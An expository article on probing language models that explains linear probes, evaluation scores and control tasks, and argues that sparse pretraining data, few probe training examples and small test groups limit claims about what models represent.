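# How data density limits claims drawn from probing language models

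## Probes, linear representations and data density

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network holds in its internal state. A researcher records the numbers a trained network computes on a set of inputs, then fits a small separate predictor to recover a known fact about each input from those numbers alone. Researchers have probed large language models and have concluded that these models represent where places are, when events happened and which statements are true. But the models' training text contains a lot about some places, periods and languages and very little about others, so a conclusion based on a whole test set may not hold for the items that the text rarely covers.

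### Activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the dominant design for language models, every layer computes a correction and adds it to the list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the step roughly as

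h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention + MLP

where h(ℓ) is the list after layer ℓ. The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP term (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's list by itself. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. It is long: 4,096 numbers in the smallest model of Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, and 8,192 in the largest.

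A single number in the list seldom has a meaning of its own. Barez and colleagues explain that one neuron often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. Reading a property from an activation therefore requires combining many numbers.

### Training a probe

A probe combines a layer's activations into a prediction. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they attached a linear classifier to every layer of a network to measure how well a flat boundary could separate the classes there. They kept these classifiers from influencing the network's own training, and that rule still defines probing, in which only the probe is trained while the model stays fixed.

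Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used what is now the usual method. They collected the names and coordinates of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places. They ran each name through Llama 2 and saved the activation on its last token, the first position at which the model has processed the whole name. For n names and activations of length d, the activations form a table A with n rows and d columns. A second table, Y, contains each place's true latitude and longitude. They set some places aside as a test set and fitted a separate probe for each layer on the rest.

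The fitting method was ridge regression. It looks for the table of weights W that makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The left-hand term is the total squared error of the predictions AW. The right-hand term is a penalty, the sum of the squared weights times a constant λ. Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights per coordinate could fit chance patterns in its training places and then fail on new places. With it, a weight becomes large only if that reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the predictions draw together, in the usual setup towards the average of the training items. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by cross-validation. For each value of λ, they predicted every training item from a probe fitted to the others, and they kept the value with the smallest error.

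For a yes-or-no label, such as whether a statement is true, the standard choice is logistic regression. The probe again computes a weighted sum of the activation, z = w·h + b, then converts it to a probability between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training picks the weights that give the correct labels the highest probability, and can include the same squared penalty.

### R² and AUROC

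Researchers score a probe on the items they set aside. For numerical targets the usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

If four towns lie at latitudes 10, 20, 30 and 40, their mean latitude is 25, and their squared distances from it add up to 225 + 25 + 25 + 225 = 500. A probe that predicts 15, 20, 30 and 35 is wrong by 5 degrees twice, for a squared error of 50, so its R² is 1 − 50/500 = 0.9. Predicting 25 for every town gives an R² of 0. R² can't exceed 1, but it has no lower limit. A probe that gets the order backwards and predicts 40, 30, 20 and 10 has a squared error of 2,000 and an R² of −3.

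A common score for probes on true-or-false labels is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive item above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three false ones 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The true statement has the higher score in five of the six possible true-false pairs (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can have a perfect AUROC and still put every statement on the same side of the line between "true" and "false".

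### Linear representation

A property has a linear representation in a model when a weighted sum of the activation's numbers recovers it, as if the property lay along a direction in the space of activations. For example, activations might have just two numbers, with the first plus half the second rising steadily from southern cities to northern ones. Latitude then lies along the direction (1, 0.5), and a probe only has to find those two weights.

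Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which adding the direction to an activation should also change the model's behaviour accordingly. They distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which linear directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak form, in which they are the best description of only some concepts. Successful probes are part of the evidence for the weak form. They cite features that interact nonlinearly or spread over several subspaces as evidence against the strong form, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation.

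A good probe score is treated as evidence about the model because a linear probe can do very little. It only computes a weighted sum of the activations, so it cannot look up a city or work out a latitude from a spelling. If it still places cities that were absent from the probe's training set, the argument goes, the information must already be in the activations in a simple form, and the model's pretraining is the obvious source. Gurnee and Tegmark relied on this reasoning to report a map of the world in the largest Llama 2 model, where a linear probe reached an R² of 0.91. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer of 256 neurons raised the figure only to 0.93.

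The probe also learns something of its own, which weakens the argument. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) considers what a score of 87.8 should be compared with. One option is the score from a network with random weights, whose activations already predict some properties fairly well. Another is the score on a control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. This task gives words random labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising, and its score is subtracted from the probe's score on the real task. Linear probes tend to keep most of their lead under this test, while more complex ones often lose it.

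A low probe score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the property may be missing from the activations or present in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. Barez and colleagues include "not encoded" among the conclusions that a poor probe result does not justify. Readers will be tempted to draw that conclusion about a rarely mentioned region or language.

### Readable information and used information

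A probe shows that someone outside the model can read a property from its activations, but not whether the model's later layers use that property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on tasks where a grammatical property such as verb tense was no help. Probes recovered the property from these models about as well as from models that needed it.

Later work has measured the gap. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer picked out the correct answer in 74% of trials where the model had given a wrong one; chance was about 2%. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) used a linear method to recover an organism's category, for instance that a dolphin is a cetacean. In Qwen3 14B, an open model, the method found the right category for 80% of items.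 When they pushed the activations along the same directions to make the model prefer a different category, they succeeded in only 12% of cases. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the two figures were 90% and 65%, so the gap depends a good deal on the model.

A probe direction can affect a model's behaviour and still be a poor guide to the mechanism. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took such a direction from a probe for true and false statements on Gemma 2 9B and split it into simpler components. Only 2 of the 16 components with the largest weight in the probe were also among the 16 that the model's answers were most sensitive to. Removing components that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers. Removing an equal number that ranked high for the probe alone flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

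Probing is still useful, but a probe score only supports claims about what information is present and readable in a model's representations. Claims about whether the model uses that information need an intervention like those carried out by Sakata and Tiwari and their colleagues.

### Data density

Data density is the amount of text about a region, language or concept in a model's pretraining data. Researchers have no single way to measure it, and their options depend mostly on whether the developer has published the training corpus.

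When a corpus is open, researchers can count how often a phrase appears in it. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built search and counting tools for ten large corpora, including the Pile and RedPajama. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, indexed 46 terabytes of web text, in which anyone can count a short phrase in under half a second. As *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out for whole sentences, an exact match misses every copy with a different quotation mark or line break, so the count is a lower bound on exposure, and a count of zero may only mean that the query failed. Counts for short names can instead be too high, because a search for "Georgia" combines mentions of the country and the American state.

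How often a name appears is also weak evidence of whether a particular fact appeared with it. Researchers therefore measure co-occurrence, which is how often the two terms of a fact, such as a country and its largest city, appear close together. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, searched for about 10,000 terms in the roughly two trillion tokens used to train the open OLMo models, and counted a pair whenever both terms fell within one training sequence. Counting by whole document instead gave slightly higher figures, because models train on fixed-length sequences that often split a document. Researchers choose different windows for counting; *Counting Clues* (2025) relies on a tool that allows at most 1,000 tokens.

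For languages, the natural measure of data density is share of the corpus. In the token counts from *MrBERT* (2026), which describes a family of multilingual models, English makes up 4.12 trillion of 6.11 trillion tokens, about two thirds. Irish has 638 million, around one token in 10,000, and Occitan has 191 million. The training mix in *TokEval* (2026) contains 266 times as much Russian as Tamil, measured in bytes, a gap meant to resemble those in most real datasets. The ratio would be different in characters, since a Tamil character takes up more bytes than a Russian one.

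A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training. Galician has the fewest tokens of any language in the collection behind *XDoGE* (2025), about 213 million. In the MrBERT counts it has 5.2 billion, about 24 times as many, so how low-resource a language appears depends partly on who gathered the text and how.

Most developers of leading models do not publish their corpora, so researchers have to rely on stand-ins. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) reports an indirect estimate of language shares, made by having a model generate 100,000 random sequences and identifying their languages. The method was checked by rank correlation with the published figures for Llama 2, one of the few models whose developers disclosed them. This tests the order of the languages but leaves their exact shares uncertain. For places and people, Wikipedia page views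 are a convenient stand-in. They measure how often readers look something up, which presumably tracks how much is written about it, though a local landmark with a large literature in Bengali could easily have few views on the English site.

### From an average score to a claim

Probing papers usually report one score per dataset, averaged over all its test items, and then tend to make claims that go beyond the dataset. A good R² on a list of place names becomes a finding about "the world", and a good AUROC on a set of statements becomes one about "truth". These broader claims depend on several conditions that an average score cannot establish.

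A probing result applies to a whole domain only if the test items represent that domain. Gurnee and Tegmark removed places whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views in three years. This is a sensible way to clean the data, but it limits their result about "the world" to places that Wikipedia's readers look up. Belinkov warned in 2021 that datasets represent their tasks imperfectly and that hardly anyone had studied how a probing dataset's composition affects the result.

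The probe also has to do about as well on sparse groups (regions, languages, periods or concepts with low data density) as it does overall. If these groups make up one in twenty test items, the probe can fail on all of them and its average score will drop only slightly.

A probe's score has to come from the property that the claim names. Gurnee and Tegmark describe how their own experiment could fail to meet this requirement. Suppose a model had only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe could weight each feature by that country's latitude and so put every city at its country's centre. The R² would be respectable, but the map would have come from the probe's training labels. Where text is scarce, a model may well have learned which country a town belongs to and little else about it. A claim about the world therefore needs evidence that the probe can also tell one town from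 another within countries that have little text about them.

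## Three kinds of sparsity and how each affects a probe's score

"Sparse" can refer to a shortage of pretraining text, of training examples for the probe, or of test items. A probe can misplace a country's towns even though the model has learned where they are, because the probe's training set may include too few of them. The test set may also contain so few that the result means little.

These shortages usually occur together. Few people write about a small town in Burkina Faso and few look it up, so a researcher who selects places by Wikipedia page views will leave it out of both the training set and the test set. But one shortage can also occur without another. Public gazetteers list millions of place names, enough to train a probe on thousands of towns that hardly appear in the model's pretraining text. A researcher can also leave all French towns out of the probe's training set, even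 though the pretraining text contains a great deal about France.

A model may lack information because it was trained on too little text containing it. A probe trained on too few examples can fail even when the model has the information. With too few test items, the score doesn't establish whether the model has it.

### Too little pretraining text

To learn where a town is, a model has to tell its name apart from other names. This is harder when the tokeniser splits the name. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) checked which cities of more than 100,000 people had their own token in BERT, Google's 2018 language model. In the United Kingdom 46 of 67 did, and in Nigeria 2 of 92. *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models* (Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues, 2025) made a similar count for ten models. The models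 that predict the next word, as today's chatbots do, have very few city names from any continent in their vocabularies, so split names are normal for them and the vocabulary no longer indicates how much training text mentioned a city.

The early layers have to join the pieces. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes an early example in which a tokeniser split "Libertarian" into "Libert" and "arian", and researchers found neurons that responded to the whole word. To study when the joining fails, Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took about 9,000 English words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token, fed it each word in two pieces, and compared the late-layer activations for the split and whole versions. The model predicted the same next token for both versions 78% of the time in the fifth of cases where the activations were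 most alike, and 24% of the time in the fifth where they differed most. The result also depended on where the word was cut. The model read "ad" and "vanced" as "advanced", but after "advance" and "d" it continued as if the "d" began a new word. The method needs a whole-word version for comparison, so it can't cover names like Ouagadougou that the tokeniser always splits, and we still don't know how often the joining fails for rare names.

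Other names are hard because several things share them. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, give the example of Fully, a Swiss town whose name is also an English adverb. When the prompt contains only the name, the model's activation will tend to reflect the name's most common meaning in text. A probe may then put a small town where its famous namesake is. The error counts against the model, even though the prompt didn't specify which place the researcher meant. Pieces of names can be ambiguous too. *What's in a Name?* (2020) reports anecdotally that BERT had trouble with names whose first token was "To" or "In".

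Rare words, including names, are also easier for a probe to recognise than common ones, at least in BERT. A common word appears in many senses and contexts, so its activations spread out, while those of a rare word stay close together. Zhou and colleagues trained a linear probe on one sentence containing a word, then tested whether it recognised that word in new sentences. The error rate was 3% for words that occur 100 to 1,000 times in BERT's training text and 40% for words that occur more than 10 million times. The probe also made fewer errors on words split into several tokens than on whole words, 4% against 17%.

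The names of rarely mentioned countries have similar activations. Zhou and colleagues compared country names by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two activations point in the same direction. On average, a North American country name had a similarity of 0.7 or more with 5 other country names, and a South American one with 31. The pattern persisted when they put every name into identical sentences and when they used a multilingual version of BERT. Each name's activations form a tight cluster that is easy to recognise, but the clusters of some countries lie near each other. A linear probe can still separate neighbouring clusters, but it needs large weights, which the ridge penalty discourages.

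Sparse text can also raise a probe's score. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) reviews earlier work which found that a classifier can predict whether a word is rare from its static embedding, a fixed vector for the word. If the rare names in a dataset are mostly southern, a probe can improve its latitude predictions by using rarity as a cue.

### Too few training examples for the probe

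Ridge regression can fail on a small group that the model represents perfectly. Suppose a group has its own direction in activation space, along which every member has an activation of 1 and every other item has 0. The group's true latitude lies d degrees from the overall mean, and n of its members are in the probe's training set. The probe has to choose a weight w for this direction. The part of the ridge sum that depends on w is

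n(d − w)² + λw²

At the minimum, n(d − w) = λw, so the probe predicts an offset from the mean of

w = d · n/(n + λ)

With λ = 100, the probe recovers 1,000/1,100, or 91%, of the offset for a group of 1,000 examples, but only 10/110, or 9%, for a group of 10. If both groups lie 20 degrees south of the mean, the probe places the large one 18.2 degrees south and the small one 1.8 degrees south, even though the model encodes both equally well. Choosing λ by cross-validation does little to help the small group, because cross-validation minimises total error, most of which usually comes from the large groups.

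The same formula shows why a score alone can't identify the cause. If the members' activation along the direction is a instead of 1, the predicted offset becomes

d · a²n/(a²n + λ)

A group with 1,000 examples and an activation of 0.1 has a²n = 10, so the probe again gives it 9% of its offset. Weak activation therefore produces the same error as having few training examples.

The example is a bad case because the small group shares nothing with the others. If one direction encoded latitude for all places, the large groups would supply enough examples to fit its weight, and the small group would benefit even if it contributed none. Shrinkage harms a small group only to the extent that the model encodes that group's locations differently from the others.

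### Too few test items

Filtering out obscure items can raise a probe's score because it removes many of the hard cases. Suppose a probe assigns 95% of 800 well-known places to the right country, but only 50% of 200 obscure ones. Its accuracy on all 1,000 is 86%. If a popularity filter like Gurnee and Tegmark's removes 180 of the obscure places, accuracy rises to 94% with the same model and probe. The 20 remaining obscure places are too few to score precisely as a group. The filter usually applies to the training set too, so it also creates the shortage that causes shrinkage.

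Ordinary language benchmarks have a similar gap. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) reports that the tests in the BabyLM challenge, a competition for models trained on small corpora, leave out most rare words. On a new test for rare words, scores varied much more between model architectures than they did on common words. Whole languages can be missing too. Aduah and Meyer (2025) knew of no probing research that targeted African languages before their paper, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*.

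### Control tasks

An older worry is that probes score too high because they learn the task themselves. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) made this worry prominent. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. In their control task, each word kept the same random tag wherever it appeared. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

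A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes score almost the same on the real tags, but the one with a hidden layer memorises so well that its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

Aduah and Meyer applied the method to six African languages and seven models. Selectivity was positive in every layer for every language except Igbo. They point out that all seven models were trained on little text from Igbo's language family, so Igbo gains less from related languages. The amount of text in Igbo itself is a poor explanation, because the large web corpus mC4 contains 90 million tokens of Igbo but 60 million of isiXhosa and none of Luganda, and both did better.

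Later papers questioned what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) starts from the theorem that processing data can't add information to it, and proposes comparing an activation with a context-free vector for the same word to isolate what the context contributes. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) derives an error term in the difference between the two tasks, which is small when the probe fits both about equally well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) offers a counterexample. Its prompt-based probe reached 74% on random tags and so looked unselective, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. Hewitt and Liang's results are consistent with this. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy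 than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because a probe can recognise individual words more easily from the first layer.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online version, the sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels, each with K possible values, without any probe. Both sides then train a probe on those labels, use it to compress the next block, and retrain on everything sent so far. The total length is

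t₁ · log₂K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | activations)

where each probability comes from the latest probe. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code. On ELMo's lowest layer, a large probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, 96.3% against 93.7%. The code lengths had the sensible order, with 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones.

Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline for probes in 2026, but the original version works poorly for places and people. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can reproduce random labels only for words that also occurred in its training set. If each name occurs once in a list of places, the probe has never seen a held-out town's random label, so control accuracy falls to chance for any probe. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) adapts the idea to geography by shuffling the targets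 over the whole dataset and reporting the share of the control error that the real probe removes. This shuffling leaves little to predict except the average, so the comparison is close to an ordinary R².

Group-level controls are more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. One control therefore assigns each position a random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes beat the within-position control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

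The equivalent for places would be two controls. The first would give each country a random latitude, to measure how well a probe can score by recognising countries. The second would shuffle the real latitudes among the towns of each country. A probe that scores higher on the real latitudes than on the shuffled ones must be using information about towns.

Testing a probe on random labels can't show whether it detects a real property other than the intended one. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) reports on probes that predict whether a model will fail to answer a question, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.72. The average failure rate of five other models on the same question predicted the failure better, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. The probes may have detected how hard the question is for any model, and questions about rare subjects are presumably harder.

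### Separating model ignorance from probe failure

Five tests help show whether a low score on a sparse group comes from the model or the probe, but each fails in some cases.

**Learning curves.** A researcher can add training examples from the sparse group and track the probe's score on held-out items from that group. If the score keeps rising, the probe had too few examples. If it levels off at a low value, the information is probably missing or not linearly encoded. Groups should be compared at equal numbers of training examples, so a probe trained on ten towns in Burkina Faso should be compared with one trained on ten towns in France. If the French probe does just as badly, the result is not evidence about the model's knowledge of Burkina Faso. A rising curve can also mislead. In the ridge example, the score rises as the probe learns the group's average, even if it can't tell the members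 apart.

The method fails when the group runs out of items, and theory offers little help in predicting how many it needs. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, calculated from a statistical bound that about 40,000 examples would bring a probe on 4,096-number activations within 0.05 of the best possible accuracy. They undercounted the possible probes by multiplying the number of weights by the 2³² values each can take, instead of raising 2³² to the power of the number of weights. The corrected calculation gives about 73 million examples. The dataset sizes they recommended were adequate in their case studies, but the bound is too loose to show whether 200 villages are enough.

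Reweighting the small group so that each example counts 100 times raises the group's n in the ridge formula from 10 to 1,000, and its share of the offset from 9% to 91%. If this restores the probe's score on held-out items, the activations already contained the information.

Research on image and text classifiers supports this reasoning. Refitting only a network's last linear layer, which amounts to training a new probe on fixed activations, often helps minority groups on which the network does badly. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that this gain comes mainly from a better balance of groups in the refitting data. In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023), refitting on only 428 balanced images gave accuracies of 86% and 82% on the worst group in a test on images of hair.

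But a better score for the group doesn't prove that the probe now reads the right property. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that balanced refitting could improve accuracy on the worst group while leaving the classifier susceptible to misleading cues.

Reweighting can also have no effect. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) proves that when a flat boundary separates the training classes perfectly, weights don't change the boundary that a linear classifier eventually reaches. With 4,096 numbers per activation and fewer examples than that, such a boundary almost always exists. Reweighting may therefore make no difference to a yes-or-no probe trained without a penalty, and its failure to help wouldn't be evidence about the model. With a penalty, the weights do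 affect the probe, but they also magnify any errors in the ten examples.

Training a probe on one group alone removes the influence of the others and lets the probe start from that group's own average. If this probe orders the group's held-out members well where the shared probe did not, the activations contain the information, and the shared probe had shrunk it or used the wrong direction. This result would support a narrower claim than that the model has a common map of the world. A failure means little in a small group, since a probe with thousands of weights can fit ten towns exactly and still predict an eleventh badly.

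If a nonlinear probe, one with a hidden layer, succeeds where a linear probe fails, the property is present but not linearly encoded. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares the two kinds of probe at predicting whether a model would solve a problem. They did about equally well in several cases, but for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, set to reason at length, the nonlinear probe reached an AUROC of 0.76 and the linear one 0.64. Nonlinear probes memorise more easily, as Hewitt and Liang showed, and they usually need more examples than a sparse group has. If both probes fail, the model may not encode the property, or there may be too few examples to detect it.

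If a model reliably answers "Which country is this town in?" correctly across several wordings, it can produce the information. If the probe failed on the same town, it read the wrong token or layer, or was the wrong kind of probe. The choice of token could be the cause when a name is split into several tokens. Gurnee and Tegmark read the last token, Zhou and colleagues read the first, and Decoupes and colleagues averaged over all of them.

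A wrong answer is weaker evidence, because models often fail to use what they have stored. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tests whether models recognise the same name in two scripts. Among the Marathi items a model got wrong, a probe at the question mark still had 79% recall. The question format also matters. For one type of fact, *Prompting Large Language Models with Partial Knowledge for Answering Questions* (2025) found 110 known items with open questions and 436 by asking whether one statement follows from another. In multiple choice, models tend to favour famous names. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), when "none of the above" was correct, models chose it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34%. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) checked each fact behind a question separately and found that complete ignorance of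 those facts accounted for at most 5.5% of the errors.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for rare facts. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. They then asked about the encoded facts directly, in different wordings and in both directions. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest of the 13 models, had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Of those encoded facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Letting it reason before answering raised recall by 20 percentage points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones.

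Smaller models do lack many of these facts. In the open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts neither encoded nor known fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Most probing studies use open models, often within this size range, so a wrong answer from one of them is better evidence that the model lacks the fact than the same answer from Gemini 3 Pro.

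## How often a fact must appear before a linear representation forms

Merullo and colleagues measured how much text a model needs before a fact becomes linearly readable. Using open models with searchable training text, they counted how often the two terms of each fact appeared together in that text and tested how well a linear map could replace the model's own computation of the answer. They derived the map from the model itself, using eight examples for each relation, common or rare, so a shortage of training examples for a probe can't explain the differences they found.

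### Linear relational embeddings

A linear relational embedding maps the subject of a fact to its object. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) shows how to extract one from a language model. One of the relations it studies pairs musicians with instruments. Given "Miles Davis plays the", the model continues with "trumpet".

Let s be the activation on the last token of "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and let o be the final-layer activation from which the model predicts the next token. The layers in between compute o from s by some complicated function F. Near one particular musician, s₀, a linear approximation can stand in for it:

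F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀)

W is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one number of o when one number of s changes slightly. If F were exactly linear, every musician would give the same W. Hernandez and colleagues computed W and the constant part, F(s₀) − Ws₀, for eight musicians and averaged each. The result is one map for the whole relation:

LRE(s) = βWs + b

Here b is the averaged constant. The averaged slopes tend to be too shallow, so a factor β, usually above 1, steepens them.

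Faithfulness, one of two scores for how good the map is, is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same next token. It can be high even if the map ignores its input, because early in training a model may give the same answer for every subject.

Merullo and colleagues therefore relied mainly on causality, which tests the map by running it backwards. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, a researcher takes the output activation o′ of a guitarist, such as Cat Stevens, and solves for the change in s that should produce it:

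Δs = W⁺(o′ − o)

W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. The researcher adds Δs to the activation for Miles Davis and runs the rest of the model. Causality is the share of such edits that produce the intended answer. Because measuring causality involves changing the activation, a high score is evidence that the model uses the direction.

### The thresholds

Merullo and colleagues started with 25 factual relations from Hernandez's dataset, such as a country's capital or a company's chief executive. They dropped one, the continent of a landmark, because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. They tested OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion. They also tested versions of OLMo saved at eight points in training, between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. By reconstructing the training batches in order, they could count how often a pair, such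 as a country and its capital, had appeared in the training data by each point.

In OLMo-7B, the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects co-occurred correlated with the relation's causality score at 0.82. Subject frequency alone (0.66) and object frequency alone (0.59) were weaker predictors. Merullo and colleagues called a relation nearly perfectly linear if its causality was above 0.9. OLMo-7B reached that level consistently once a relation's pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average. GPT-J needed about 2,000 co-occurrences and OLMo-1B about 4,000. Some relations became linear with fewer co-occurrences.

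The thresholds held at every stage of training. A relation whose pairs passed 1,000 co-occurrences early on already had a good linear map then, while a rare relation could still lack one at the end. A thousand co-occurrences amounts to one per 41 million tokens of training text for the earliest version of the model and one per 2 billion for the last. Whether a good map formed apparently depended on the total number of exposures rather than the pair's share of the text.

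### Correct answers without a linear map

A star and its constellation appear together only about 21 times on average in the whole corpus. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B still names the right constellation 84% of the time, but the relation's causality is only 44%. Someone who looked only for a linear representation would therefore underestimate the model's recall of these facts by about half.

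The 84% may overstate what the model has learned about stars. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) examined the same dataset with a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the strongest associations it could read from the model's activation were "machining", "CNC" and "manufacturing". The model had apparently processed the name as a reference to computer-controlled machine tools. But "Cnc" is astronomers' standard abbreviation for Cancer, so a model with a few examples in its prompt could infer the constellation from the name without having learned anything about the star. If many names in the dataset have this form, part of the gap between 84% and 44% reflects the difference between reading abbreviations and recognising stars.

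Hernandez and colleagues found that GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, yet none of the linear methods they tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. A company's name seldom reveals who runs it, so GPT-J must have stored these facts and retrieved them in a way that the linear methods did not capture.

A linear relational embedding can also recover a fact that the model fails to output. When a prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J almost always repeated it and gave the true answer only 2% of the time. The embedding, applied to the subject's activation, still ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases.

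Failing to find a linear map is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. It may not even show that the fact has no linear representation, because eight examples may be too few to find one that exists. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether common concepts are more often represented linearly or are just easier to find with current methods.

### How firm the thresholds are

Three models are too few to show why their thresholds differ. OLMo-1B needed four times as many co-occurrences as OLMo-7B, so larger models may need less exposure. But GPT-J is nearly as large as OLMo-7B and needed twice as many. GPT-J was also trained on a different corpus, the Pile, where Merullo and colleagues had to count co-occurrences by whole document. Counting this way changed the OLMo counts by only about 6%, so the counting method probably doesn't explain the doubling.

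The figures are also averages over the pairs in a relation, so they are not thresholds for single facts. If one pair in a relation co-occurs 100,000 times and the other 99 never do, the average is 1,000. Relations about countries are similarly uneven, since far more people write about Paris and France than about Palau and its capital, Ngerulmud.

Rohweder and colleagues ran a small test within one relation, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo 3 7B identified both cities correctly. The linear map for capitals found the right city for 7 of the 9 countries from the original dataset, but for only 5 of the 13 they added, which appear less often in text. When it failed, it sometimes returned the country's name, as for Kazakhstan, or a famous city with some connection to the country, such as Paris for Morocco. These results are consistent with the linear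 structure weakening for rarer countries, though with so few countries the difference could be chance.

A larger objection is that nobody varied the frequencies. Merullo and colleagues say they can't make causal claims, because that would require pretraining models again on altered data. Common relations also differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency. Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the relations with the worst linear maps mostly had people or companies as answers, and suggested that the range of possible answers was too large for a linear encoding. Rohweder and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo 3 7B. Faithfulness was 7% for a person's father or mother and 5% for a company's chief executive, all relations in which almost every subject has its own answer. Such facts also tend to be rare, so a correlation over two dozen relations can't show whether rarity or the range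 of answers explains the poor maps.

The link with frequency was weaker in this newer model. Over 28 relations, the correlation between co-occurrence and faithfulness was 0.46, and a sample that small leaves an uncertainty range of roughly 0.1 to 0.7. The two studies used different scores, kinds of correlation and counts, so the weaker correlation isn't a failed replication.

Rohweder and colleagues got better results with a different measure. They used the prompt "X is known for" to estimate what the model was likely to say about each subject, without using any information about the relation being tested. How highly this estimate ranked the model's answer had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness in OLMo 3 7B, and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models. They conclude that a relation is linear to the extent that its subjects alone make the answer likely. Frequency could still be the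 underlying cause, since a model presumably learns what a place is known for from text that repeatedly mentions the two together.

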